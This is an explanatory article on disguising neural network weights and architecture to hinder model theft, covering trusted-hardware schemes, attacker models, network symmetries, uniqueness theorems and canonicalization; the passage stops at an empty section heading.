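# Heuristic obfuscation of neural network weights and architecture

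## What is being hidden when a network's weights are disguised, and from whom?

Heuristic obfuscation of a neural network means changing a trained network's weights and architecture so that it gives the same answers, but a person who obtains the files cannot easily recover the original or build on it. The owner may shuffle the network's parts, rescale its weights, insert parts that have no effect, or pad out its structure. Some schemes consist only of the disguised network. Others, including most of those from 2025 and 2026, keep a secret key in protected hardware, and the disguised weights give wrong answers without it.

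### A small network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it can turn the pixels of a photograph into a score for each object the photograph might show. The network is made of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, called the weight matrix, and adds a list of numbers, called the biases. It then applies an activation function to each result. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

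A small example network has two inputs, two neurons in a middle layer and one output. Each middle neuron has its own weight vector, which is one column of the layer's weight matrix. The first neuron has the weight vector (1, −2) and bias 0, and the second has (−1, 1) and bias 1. For the input (3, 1), the first neuron computes 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) + 0 = 1, and the second computes 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 + 1 = −1. ReLU keeps the 1 and turns the −1 into 0. The output neuron has the weights 4 and 5, so the network's answer is 4 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 4.

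The architecture is everything about this network except its weights and biases: the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the activation function and how the layers connect. Engineers usually choose the architecture, and training sets the weights. Swapping the two middle neurons, along with their output weights 4 and 5, leaves the network's answer the same for every input. Such a change is called a symmetry, and many disguises start from one. Real networks differ from this one mainly in size. BERT-Base, a language model used in many obfuscation experiments, has 110 million parameters (weights and biases), and a typical weight matrix in it is 768 by 768.

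### Why weights leave the owner's hands

An owner could keep the network on its own servers and send users only the answers, but there are several reasons to run it on the user's device instead. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites rules that limit the transfer of medical and financial data to outside servers, and the demand for privacy and quick responses. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI on phones, notes that a model on the device also keeps working without a connection.

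Apple is a large example. In June 2026 it announced models, developed with Google, that run on its devices and its servers (MacRumors, *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*, 2026). The larger of its two on-device models has 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) examined that model on a Mac without opening the model file. Apple's licence forbids decompiling and reverse engineering, and obfuscation is meant to hinder people who would do so anyway.

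Such people can learn a lot from a packaged model. According to Huang and colleagues, the file on a phone contains the network's structure, its trained weights, the format of its inputs and outputs, and often extras such as a list of labels or a vocabulary. On Android, the file is typically in the app's assets folder, according to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025).

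Many developers have left the model file unprotected. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers searched three app stores with a tool called ModelXray and found that between 34% and 76% of the models had no protection, depending on the store. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a finding that models could still be extracted from 66% of the apps that did protect or encrypt them. These surveys cover ordinary app models and provide little evidence of how well a company such as Apple guards a flagship model, but they show that the file is often easy to get.

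### What trusted hardware can and cannot do

Encrypting the weights protects them only in storage. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the processor needs the decrypted weights to run the model, and attackers can then read them from memory. Homomorphic encryption avoids this exposure by computing directly on encrypted numbers, but *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it needs several orders of magnitude more computing resources than ordinary computation.

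A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an alternative with less overhead. It is a part of the processor that the hardware isolates from everything else, so even the operating system cannot read the code and data inside. Intel SGX, AMD SEV and Arm TrustZone are the usual examples. TrustZone, which is common in phones, gives the processor a secure and a non-secure state and reserves regions of memory that software in the non-secure state cannot access.

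Running a whole network inside a TEE is slow because a TEE normally has no graphics processor (GPU). Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, cite slowdowns of up to 50 times. The TZ-LLM team found that an eight-billion-parameter language model on the processor of a small Arm board took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt before it began to answer. Designers therefore split the work between the TEE and a GPU outside it. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, multiplications by weight matrices make up about 66% of the computation, according to Wang, Dong and colleagues, in *Game of Arrows*. These multiplications go to the GPU, and the weights have to go with them, so designers use obfuscation to protect the weights outside the TEE.

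Better hardware could remove the need for obfuscation. TZ-LLM lets a phone's trusted execution environment use the phone's AI accelerator, and it generated text only 1.3% to 4.9% slower than an unprotected version. Some recent Nvidia GPUs also have protected modes. Researchers who study obfuscation set such hardware aside, usually because most devices lack it.

### Three attackers

How much a disguise has to withstand depends on what the attacker can see. Three positions recur in the literature.

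**The file holder** has a complete disguised model that runs by itself. This attacker can read every number in it, feed it any input and take as long as necessary. Song and colleagues describe such an attacker, a paying customer who uses the model as agreed but also converts its format and examines its data to work out the architecture and parameters. The file holder can already use the model, but the disguise can still hide the original design and withhold the weights in a form that somebody could retrain for another purpose.

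**The GPU observer** owns a device on which a TEE keeps the key. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) compares the arrangement to a lock and key, and it works in three steps:

1. The owner or the TEE uses a secret key to turn a weight matrix W into obfuscated weights W*.
2. The GPU receives an input X and returns the product X·W*.
3. The TEE uses the key to convert X·W* into X·W, the result that the original weights would have given.

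The third step must take far less computation than the multiplication itself, or the TEE might as well do all the work. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes the tradeoff between this requirement and security. The attacker can read the GPU's memory. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) assume an "honest-but-curious" owner, who lets the protocol run correctly but records everything that passes between the TEE and the GPU. Because the TEE changes its keys every few rounds, the record eventually includes several copies of the same matrix, each disguised differently.

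Zhou and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, also assume that the TEE leaks nothing through side channels such as timing or power use. But researchers have published side-channel attacks on networks inside TEEs, so a defence that holds under this assumption may still fail on a real device.

**The outside observer** has no readable weights, only a packaged app or traces of a program as it runs, so the architecture is the natural target. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that identified network architectures from the timing of operations on a phone's GPU, with 97.2% accuracy even when the operations' names were scrambled. Another attack they review, REDLC, turned compiled programs back into editable models with 99% accuracy across 18 common networks.

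One attacker can move between these positions, and a defence that stops her in one may not stop her in the next. Nayan and colleagues imagine an attacker who downloads a health app that diagnoses skin cancer. She unpacks the app and finds the model encrypted, then tries to read it from memory, but it runs in a TEE. Next she listens to the traffic between the TEE and the rest of the phone, but random shuffling defeats her. Finally, she sends the model chosen inputs and trains a copy on its outputs.

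### What the attacker wants

The hardest goal for an attacker is to recover the exact weights. Even full success leaves some ambiguity, because symmetries make many sets of weights equivalent and the attacker cannot tell from the network's behaviour which set the owner trained.

The architecture is less valuable than the weights. Knowing it can save a competitor design work and helps an attacker choose a public model to start from. In much of the research on TEEs, the attacker already knows it. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, assume that an attacker can infer the architecture, or an equivalent one, from the exposed part of the model and its outputs.

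Most attacks on TEE schemes aim for a surrogate, a copy that performs about as well as the protected model (the victim) but need not have the same weights. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the surrogate's accuracy on a classification task is within five percentage points of the victim's. This criterion suits the commercial threat, since a thief who wants to avoid fees or sell copies doesn't need the exact weights. A scheme can therefore fail even if it keeps those weights secret.

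A fourth goal concerns the model's origin. An attacker may use fingerprinting techniques to find out which public model the owner started from. A thief may also disguise a stolen model so that its owner cannot recognise it. A watermark, which is a hidden mark in the model, can then support the owner's claim of theft, though it does not prevent theft. *THEMIS* (2025) adds watermarks to models already on devices.

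Stealing a model can also help an attacker fool it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a tool, REOM, that converts compiled phone models into a form that attackers can analyse. Inputs designed to fool the models then succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks without that access.

### The public checkpoint

Few developers train a large model from scratch. They usually take a public checkpoint, the openly available weights of a model somebody else has trained, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own data. Fine-tuning costs much less than training from scratch, and the private model keeps the general abilities of the public one.

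A public checkpoint also gives the attacker a reference copy that resembles the private model fine-tuned from it, because fine-tuning tends to change weights only slightly. Wang and colleagues assume that every victim model was fine-tuned from a public model that the attacker can identify and download. They also assume that the attacker can query the victim to collect labelled examples, numbering fewer than 1% of those in the original training set. Zhou and colleagues make much the same assumptions.

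The assumption fits the typical app developer but not an owner who trains from scratch, and Wang and colleagues accept that weaker disguises may be good enough in that case. Apple calls its larger on-device model "custom-built in collaboration with Google", so it is unclear whether an attacker could find a closely related public model.

### The two ends of the scale

An attacker with a public checkpoint and a small set of labelled examples can build a decent surrogate without seeing any private weights, so an attack on a disguise has to be judged by how much it improves on that surrogate. Researchers compare the attack's accuracy with two reference points. The black-box baseline is the accuracy the attacker reaches by fine-tuning the public checkpoint on the labelled examples, with the private model entirely inside a TEE. The white-box reference is the accuracy the attacker reaches with the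 private weights fully exposed.

Zhou and colleagues measured both for ten combinations of model and task. Some of their results, in per cent:

| Model and task | Black-box baseline | White-box reference |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, recognising 100 kinds of image | 68.44 | 90.44 |
| BERT-Base, judging whether a text is positive | 58.20 | 93.16 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same task | 51.17 | 94.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, judging whether one sentence follows from another | 72.36 | 91.41 |
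| Average of all ten | 62.51 | 91.11 |

On average, then, an attack that ends near 62.5% has gained nothing from the disguised weights, and the disguise has given no protection against one that ends near 91%.

The lower end of the scale is uncertain. Judging whether a text is positive has only two possible answers, so a score of 51.17% is barely better than random guessing. An attacker who fine-tuned more skilfully might do better without touching the private weights, which would shorten the scale. Zhou and colleagues call the baseline an empirical reference point, not a formal bound. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

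Papers often report the surrogate's accuracy divided by the black-box baseline, but this ratio is hard to compare across papers. When the weights are fully exposed, the average ratio is 1.46 in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 1.70 in Wang and colleagues', and 4.28 in those of Zhang and colleagues, who used different image models and tasks. A ratio of 1.45 therefore means almost complete theft in Zhou and colleagues' experiments but a fairly successful defence in Zhang and colleagues'.

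### What "heuristic" means

A scheme is heuristic if the case for its security rests on the attacks its designers tried, rather than on a proof that also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. Zhou and colleagues call the existing TEE schemes "largely heuristic" and say that designers usually show that a few obvious ways of undoing the disguise fail, then declare it secure. Song and colleagues are more careful about their own scheme, which needs no TEE, and say that it makes recovery harder "under the evaluated reverse-engineering conditions". Neither kind of claim amounts to a formal security definition, which would state what an attacker may see and do and what counts as a break.

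One common test can make obfuscated weights look better protected than they are. The attacker loads the weights unchanged into a surrogate and fine-tunes it on the small labelled set. Wang and colleagues tried this against five schemes and reached only 0.62 to 0.68 times the accuracy of the black-box baseline, so the disguised weights were a worse starting point than the public checkpoint. Several earlier papers had presented similar results as evidence of protection. When Wang and colleagues attacked the same five schemes with a method that exploited how the disguises work, the ratio rose to between 1.64 and 1.68, compared with 1.70 for unprotected weights.

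## Which changes to the weights leave a network's behaviour the same?

An attacker who wants to undo a disguise needs to know which changes the owner could have made. If the disguised model runs by itself and keeps its architecture, the only changes that preserve its answers are symmetries. Researchers have worked out the symmetries of the common types of layer, and for some networks they have proved that no others exist.

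### Shuffling and rescaling neurons

The following network has two inputs, two neurons in its hidden (middle) layer and one output:

y = 1·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) + 5·ReLU(2x₂)

Neuron A has the weight vector (3, 4) and the output weight 1. Neuron B has the weight vector (0, 2) and the output weight 5. There are no biases. For the input (1, 1), A computes 7 and B computes 2, so the output is y = 1 × 7 + 5 × 2 = 17.

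To disguise the network, the owner can swap the neurons as in the earlier example, which only changes the order of a sum. The owner can also scale them. Doubling A's weight vector doubles A's result, and halving A's output weight cancels the effect. In the same way, the owner can halve B's weight vector and double its output weight. After the swap and the scaling, the network is

y = 10·ReLU(x₂) + ½·ReLU(6x₁ + 8x₂)

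For the input (1, 1) it gives 10 × 1 + ½ × 14 = 17, as before. For (2, −1), where B is inactive, both versions give 2.

The same changes work for a hidden layer of any size. Let x be the input, W₁ the weight matrix of the hidden layer and W₂ that of the output layer. The diagonal matrix D holds the scaling factors, and the permutation matrix Π reorders the neurons. The disguise replaces the two weight matrices as follows:

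W₁ → W₁DΠ and W₂ → Π⁻¹D⁻¹W₂

The output stays the same because

ReLU(xW₁DΠ)·Π⁻¹D⁻¹W₂ = ReLU(xW₁)·DΠΠ⁻¹D⁻¹·W₂ = ReLU(xW₁)·W₂

Moving DΠ out of the ReLU is the only step that depends on the activation function. Π can move because ReLU acts on each number separately, so reordering the numbers before ReLU gives the same result as reordering them after. D can move because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c. If the hidden layer has biases, they change in the same way as the columns of W₁. In the example, D has 2 and ½ on its diagonal and Π swaps two columns, so the rows of W₁ change from (3, 0) and (4, 2) to (0, 6) and (1, 8), and W₂ changes from (1, 5) to (10, ½).

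The scaling factors have to be positive. If the owner multiplied A's weight vector and its output weight by −1, A would compute ReLU(−7) = 0 for the input (1, 1), and the answer would fall from 17 to 10.

Permutation works with any activation function, as *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) notes, but scaling does not. The function tanh, common in older networks, maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. Doubling its input does not double its output, since tanh(2) is about 0.96 and 2 × tanh(1) is about 1.52. But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so the owner can flip the sign of a neuron's weight vector, bias and output weight together. The diagonal of D can therefore contain only 1 and −1 for tanh. A tanh network with two hidden neurons has eight equivalent settings (two orders times four choices of sign), while a ReLU network has infinitely many. GELU, the activation function in BERT,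 allows neither scaling nor sign flips of single neurons. Schemes that keep a key in trusted hardware avoid this limit, because the TEE can undo the scaling before the activation function is applied.

In a deeper network, each hidden layer can have its own D and Π. The weight matrix between two hidden layers then gains a factor on each side. The left factor undoes the change to the previous layer, and the right factor applies the next layer's D and Π. The network's inputs and final outputs keep their order, as *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) specifies, because the user has to supply the inputs and read the outputs. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) describes the same symmetries for convolutional layers, which many image models use, and for residual blocks, which add their input to their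 output.

A layer of 768 neurons has 768! possible orders, a number with 1,885 digits. An attacker may not have to try them one by one, so the size of this number does not show that the original order is hard to find. Thieves can use the symmetries too. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used shuffling and scaling to make inserted neurons blend in with the original ones and so defeat watermark checks.

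### Attention heads

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called its hidden state. Attention layers pass information between tokens. Each attention layer consists of several heads, and each head works as follows:

1. It multiplies every token's hidden state by three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce a query, a key and a value.
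2. It scores each pair of tokens by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other, number by number, and adding the results.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and the head averages the values in those proportions.
4. A fourth matrix, W_O, converts the average into the head's contribution to the hidden state.

The layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so the owner can reorder the heads freely. The owner can also change the weights inside a head. Only the product of queries and keys affects the scores, so an invertible matrix M can go into the queries if its inverse goes into the keys:

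W_Q → W_Q·M and W_K → W_K·(M⁻¹)ᵀ

(The ᵀ means that rows and columns trade places.) For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have the score 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Let M be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The query becomes (1, 3) and the key becomes (2, 1), and the score is still 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. Another invertible matrix, N, can go between the values and the output:

W_V → W_V·N and W_O → N⁻¹·W_O

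These changes allow much more variety than shuffling and scaling. M and N can mix all the numbers within a head because there is no activation function between the two matrices they change. In an ordinary layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which leaves only a scaling factor per neuron, as *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) points out. In BERT-Base, each head is 64 numbers wide, so its M and N have 4,096 entries each.

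The owner cannot mix numbers from different heads, however, because each head applies its own softmax. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) tested this on an attention layer with two heads of width four, applying the same reordering to the queries, keys and values. Of the 40,320 reorderings of the eight positions, only the 1,152 that kept each head's four numbers together preserved the output. A disguise that shuffles an attention layer as if it were one large layer of neurons would therefore almost always break the model.

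### What rotary encoding and gates restrict

Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers need some way to encode position. The original transformer added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to the input, which does not change the symmetries of attention. Many recent language models instead use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score between a query and a key then depends on how far apart their tokens are.

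This rotation sits between the query and the key, where M and its inverse would have to cancel. They still cancel if applying M before the rotation gives the same result as applying it after. Rotating a pair by a further angle or scaling both its numbers by the same factor meets this condition, but scaling only one of them does not. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) showed that M has to consist of 2-by-2 blocks, one for each pair, that only rotate and scale. For a head of width 64, the owner can therefore choose only 64 numbers instead of 4,096. The matrix N between values and output can still be any invertible matrix, and the owner can still reorder the heads.

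The other main part of a transformer is the feed-forward layer, a pair of weight matrices with an activation function between them. Many recent models use a gated version, in which each neuron applies two weight vectors, called "gate" and "up", to its input. The neuron passes the gate result through the activation function and multiplies it by the up result. A "down" matrix then maps these products to the layer's output. A shuffle has to move each neuron's gate, up and down weights together. The owner can also multiply a neuron's up weights by any non-zero number, even a negative one, and divide its down weights by the same number. The owner usually cannot rescale the gate weights this way, because SiLU, the usual activation function there, does not scale as ReLU does.

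### Rotating the hidden state

The symmetries so far involve only one layer or two neighbouring layers, but another changes the whole transformer at once. Every block reads the hidden state and adds its output back to it. The owner can rotate the hidden state if every matrix that writes to it applies the rotation and every matrix that reads it undoes the rotation.

Normalisation, which rescales the hidden state before each block uses it, limits which changes leave the network's behaviour the same. RMSNorm, a common type, divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its numbers, which is its length apart from a constant factor. Rotation preserves length, so rotating before or after normalising gives the same result. For example, the hidden state (5, 12) has length 13, and a quarter turn changes it to (−12, 5), which also has length 13. Doubling only the first number would change the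 length to about 15.6 and alter the network's output. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) explains that normalisation narrows the possible changes from all invertible matrices to the orthogonal ones, which are rotations and reflections.

*SliceGPT* (2024) states the rule as RMSNorm(XQ)·Qᵀ = RMSNorm(X), where Q is an orthogonal matrix and each row of X is one token's hidden state. The owner multiplies the matrices that write to the hidden state, such as W_O, on the right by Q. The matrices that read it, such as W_Q, W_K and W_V, are multiplied on the left by Qᵀ, the inverse of Q. The table that turns tokens into their first hidden states also needs Q, and the matrix that produces the final output needs Qᵀ. For a hidden state of 768 numbers, the owner can choose 294,528 independent rotation angles.

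Rotary encoding and gates do not restrict Q, because Q and Qᵀ cancel in the multiplication that produces the queries, keys and gate values. *QuaRot* (2024) applies such rotations to models with gated layers. Most versions of RMSNorm also multiply each number by its own learned factor, which would break the symmetry, so the owner must first move these factors into the next weight matrices. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that this step is unnecessary if the layer uses a single factor for all the numbers.

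LayerNorm, an older type of normalisation found in BERT, allows fewer rotations. It subtracts the average of the numbers before dividing, so it treats the direction in which all the numbers are equal differently from the others, and most rotations would move that direction. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), the owner can move the subtraction into neighbouring weight matrices, which gives an equivalent model that uses RMSNorm and can be rotated freely.

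### When tanh networks have no other symmetries

Uniqueness theorems give conditions under which two networks that compute the same function must be related by the known symmetries. Where those conditions hold, an owner cannot find a new symmetry that attackers do not know. The theorems all concern exact equality, so an owner who accepts small changes in the network's outputs has more freedom.

The question goes back at least to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990, and the first answers concerned tanh and similar functions. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that a tanh network with one hidden layer is unique up to the order and signs of its neurons if it meets three conditions:

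- No neuron has output weights that are all zero.
- No neuron has a weight vector that is all zeros.
- No two neurons have the same weight vector and bias, or exactly opposite ones.

Any other network that meets these conditions and computes the same function must have the same number of neurons. A network that breaks one of the conditions contains a neuron that the owner could remove or merge with another.

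*Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) gives a short proof. The difference between the two networks must be zero for every input. The proof writes out this difference and combines the terms of any two neurons that match, up to sign, across the networks. The remaining tanh terms all differ, so they cannot cancel for every input unless their output weights are zero. An unmatched neuron would therefore have zero output weight, which breaks the first condition, and matched neurons must have the same output weights.

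In 1994, Věra Kůrková and Paul Kainen extended this kind of analysis, still for networks with one hidden layer, to a broader class of activation functions, including functions that level off at both ends. In the same year, Charles Fefferman proved uniqueness for tanh networks with any number of layers. His theorem excludes zero weights and biases, biases of equal size within a layer, and certain simple ratios between weights. These conditions came from his method of proof, as *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) explains, and Fefferman suggested looking for weaker ones. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) later settled the tanh case without his conditions.

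### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

ReLU networks are harder to analyse because a ReLU discards information whenever its input is negative. For one hidden layer and one output, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives conditions that are easy to check on a small network. If a network meets all three, permutation and positive scaling are its only symmetries:

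- Every output weight is non-zero.
- No neuron's weight vector and bias, taken together, are a multiple of another neuron's.
- If each weight vector is multiplied by its output weight, no selection of the resulting vectors adds up to zero, whatever signs they have.

The two-neuron network above meets these conditions. Its output weights are 1 and 5, and (3, 4) is not a multiple of (0, 2). Multiplying each vector by its output weight gives (3, 4) and (0, 10), and neither these vectors nor their sum or difference is zero. So every other two-neuron ReLU network that computes the same function is a shuffled and rescaled copy of this one.

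The last condition is necessary because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. A neuron can thus change direction if other neurons make up for the difference. Ramakrishnan gives an example in which three neurons all do so:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

= ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

Both sides are equal at every input, for example −6 at (0, 0) and −5 at (3, 0), although no shuffling or positive scaling turns one into the other. Such coincidences are rare among randomly chosen weights.

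The theorems for deeper networks are weaker. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert (2020) considered networks in which the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two and no layer is wider than the one before. They proved that each such architecture has a region of weight settings that are unique up to permutation and scaling, but only when compared with other "generic" settings, meaning those free of special coincidences.

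Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, stated a similar theorem for networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Their proof used a lemma that Ramakrishnan's three-neuron example contradicts. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, have since used a new geometric method to prove a broader theorem, which compares the settings in the region with all others. This theorem requires only that the input and all hidden layers be at least two wide, so it covers every architecture in the 2023 theorem that has at least two inputs.

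"Most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures. Their theorem shows that a region of unique settings exists, but the region may be small, and a trained network may lie outside it. Grigsby and colleagues describe four ways in which further, "hidden" symmetries arise:

- A neuron is never active, so small changes to its weights have no effect.
- Two neurons in neighbouring layers are never active at the same time, so the weight between them does not matter.
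- A later ReLU erases distinctions that earlier layers made.
- The outputs of a layer all lie in a flat subspace, so a neuron in the next layer can tilt its weight vector without changing its results.

To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, they generated 5,000 random networks for each of several architectures. They counted the independent ways in which small changes to the weights altered the function. A count below the maximum reveals a hidden symmetry, and the maximum suggests that there is none. The share of networks that reached the maximum was:

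| Width of input and hidden layers | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

The share fell sharply with depth. It rose when the input and hidden layers widened together, but fell slightly when only the hidden layers widened. These networks were tiny and untrained, and the method can undercount, so the figures do not apply directly to commercial models. But they suggest that deep ReLU networks often have symmetries beyond permutation and scaling.

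A network can have hidden symmetries even without redundant neurons. Grillo and Montúfar constructed minimal networks with a continuous range of them. Networks that compute the same function can also differ in their number of layers. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which has two hidden layers on the left and one on the right. They also describe all the symmetries of ReLU networks on inputs between 0 and 1, apart from certain degenerate networks, by translating each network into a logical formula. Two networks then compute the same function exactly when the rules of the logic can turn one formula into the other.

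Since a thief does not need the exact weights, hidden symmetries probably offer an owner little protection. They matter more to someone trying to prove that one set of weights is a disguised copy of another. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) provides an efficient test for this, but only for generic weights in a class of three-layer networks.

### Uniqueness results for transformers

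Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem about single attention layers without rotary encoding. The theorem applies when every weight matrix in a head has full rank, so that none of the head's dimensions is redundant, and the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ differs from head to head. If two layers meet these conditions and compute the same function, they have the same number of heads and differ only in the order of the heads and in the matrices M and N. Randomly chosen weights meet both conditions with probability 1.

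The heads have to differ because the combined output of heads with the same queries and keys can be divided between them in many ways. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to split one head into two that use the same attention proportions. One might contribute 30% of the original output and the other 70%, or any other shares that add up to 100%.

Tran and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for rotary encoding in 2026. The matrices again need full rank. For each distance between tokens, a head's query and key matrices are multiplied with the rotation for that distance between them. These products must not be zero, and no two heads may have the same products at every distance. Under these conditions, the only symmetries are reordering the heads, making compensating changes to the query and key matrices with the rotate-and-scale blocks, and making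 compensating changes to the value and output matrices with any invertible matrix.

Both theorems cover one attention layer at a time. A whole transformer also has feed-forward layers and a hidden state that all its blocks share, and Tran and colleagues know of no complete list of symmetries across the layers of a deep model. The known symmetries are enough to disguise a model's weights, but nobody has proved that a large language model has no others.

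## Can shuffling and rescaling be undone from the disguised weights alone?

Because shuffling and positive scaling leave a network's outputs unchanged, a thief can run the disguised copy as is and usually fine-tune it. The disguise hides only the neurons' original numbering and the original scale of their weights. These matter mainly as evidence of where the model came from, so the person applying the disguise is often the thief. *Ghost in the Transformer*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, notes that some developers claim to have trained a model themselves when they clearly derived it from a public one. If they shuffle the neurons first, a weight-by-weight comparison no longer reveals the source.

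Extreme scaling can make fine-tuning difficult. Suppose the owner of the two-neuron network above multiplies neuron A's weight vector, (3, 4), by a million and divides its output weight by a million. The answers stay the same, but a training step that changes the output weight by 0.001 now shifts the answer for the input (1, 1) by 7,000. The thief can avoid this by rescaling the neurons before training.

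Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth (2019), in *MIMOSANET*, built a disguise that rescaling does not remove. They split neurons and added others that cancel out, choosing weights of very different sizes so that the network's answers depend on a delicate balance between them. They tested it on a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy. Random changes of 5% to the weights lowered the original network's accuracy by no more than 0.2%, but changes of less than 1% reduced the disguised version's accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing. Further training also ruined the disguised version unless the weights hardly changed. The protection lasts only as long as a thief cannot find and remove the extra neurons.

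### A standard form for every copy

Canonicalization converts all the disguised copies of a network to one standard representative, the canonical form. For a ReLU network it works as follows:

1. In the first hidden layer, divide each neuron's weight vector and bias by the length of the weight vector, which then has length 1.
2. Multiply the neuron's outgoing weights by the same length.
3. Sort the neurons by a fixed rule, such as largest first weight first, and move their outgoing weights with them.
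4. Repeat these steps for each later hidden layer, but leave the outputs in their original order and scale.

The two-neuron network and its disguised copy both end up in the same form:

| Step | Original | Disguised copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight vectors | (3, 4) and (0, 2) | (0, 1) and (6, 8) |
| Output weights | 1 and 5 | 10 and ½ |
| Lengths | 5 and 2 | 1 and 10 |
| Vectors after scaling | (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) | (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) |
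| Output weights after scaling | 5 and 10 | 10 and 5 |
| Vectors after sorting | (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) |
| Output weights after sorting | 5 and 10 | 5 and 10 |

Putting a deep network into standard form takes only one pass through its layers, because once a layer is in standard form, the next weight matrix is disguised only by its own layer's shuffling and rescaling. The pass also takes little computation, since sorting a layer of 768 neurons requires only several thousand comparisons despite the enormous number of possible orders.

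The same division works for biases. If A had a bias of 10, dividing by 5 would give 2. In the disguised copy the bias would be 20, and dividing by 10 would also give 2. A neuron whose weights are all zero can't be rescaled this way because its weight vector has length zero, but its output is constant, so its contribution can be added to the next layer's biases.

Ties are harmless too. When two neurons have the same first weight, the sorting rule can compare their second weights, and so on, ending with their biases. If all of these match, the two neurons compute the same thing, and adding their outgoing weights merges them into one.

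Computers store a limited number of digits, so rounding after scaling can change the last digit of a weight. The canonical forms of two copies then agree only approximately, and neurons with nearly equal first weights may be sorted differently. An examiner can pair each neuron with its closest counterpart instead of relying on the sorted order.

Quantization, which stores weights as small whole numbers and a scale factor, rounds much more coarsely. If every neuron has its own scale factor, rescaling a neuron changes that factor and leaves the whole numbers unchanged. If the layer shares one factor, neurons with small weights lose detail. For example, dividing the weights (3, 4) by ten gives (0.3, 0.4), which rounds to (0, 0). Canonicalization cannot restore the lost digits, but the disguised model lacks them too, so it may give worse answers.

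Other activation functions need different rules. For tanh, the algorithm leaves the lengths unchanged and standardizes the signs, for instance by making each neuron's first non-zero weight positive. For GELU, it only has to sort the neurons.

### What is really lost

Nobody can tell for certain from the disguised copy alone which order and scale the owner started with, but little information is missing. Recording the order of 768 neurons takes about 6,260 bits, less than a kilobyte, and the scale adds one number per neuron. By comparison, a 768 by 768 weight matrix has almost 590,000 entries. The original order is also arbitrary, because training normally starts from random weights drawn the same way for every neuron in a layer.

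An attacker may be able to guess the original scale. Many developers train with weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Rescaling a neuron changes this penalty, which is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights have the same length. If the lengths are 5 and 1, the penalty is 25 + 1 = 26, and rescaling both to √5 reduces it to 10. An attacker could therefore balance every neuron this way and probably come fairly close to the original weights, but could not check the result.

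Canonicalization removes only the symmetries it was designed for. For example, the two sides of Ramakrishnan's three-neuron identity compute the same function but have different canonical forms. Matching canonical forms therefore prove that two networks compute the same function, but networks whose forms differ may also compute the same function.

### Quantities that a symmetry cannot change

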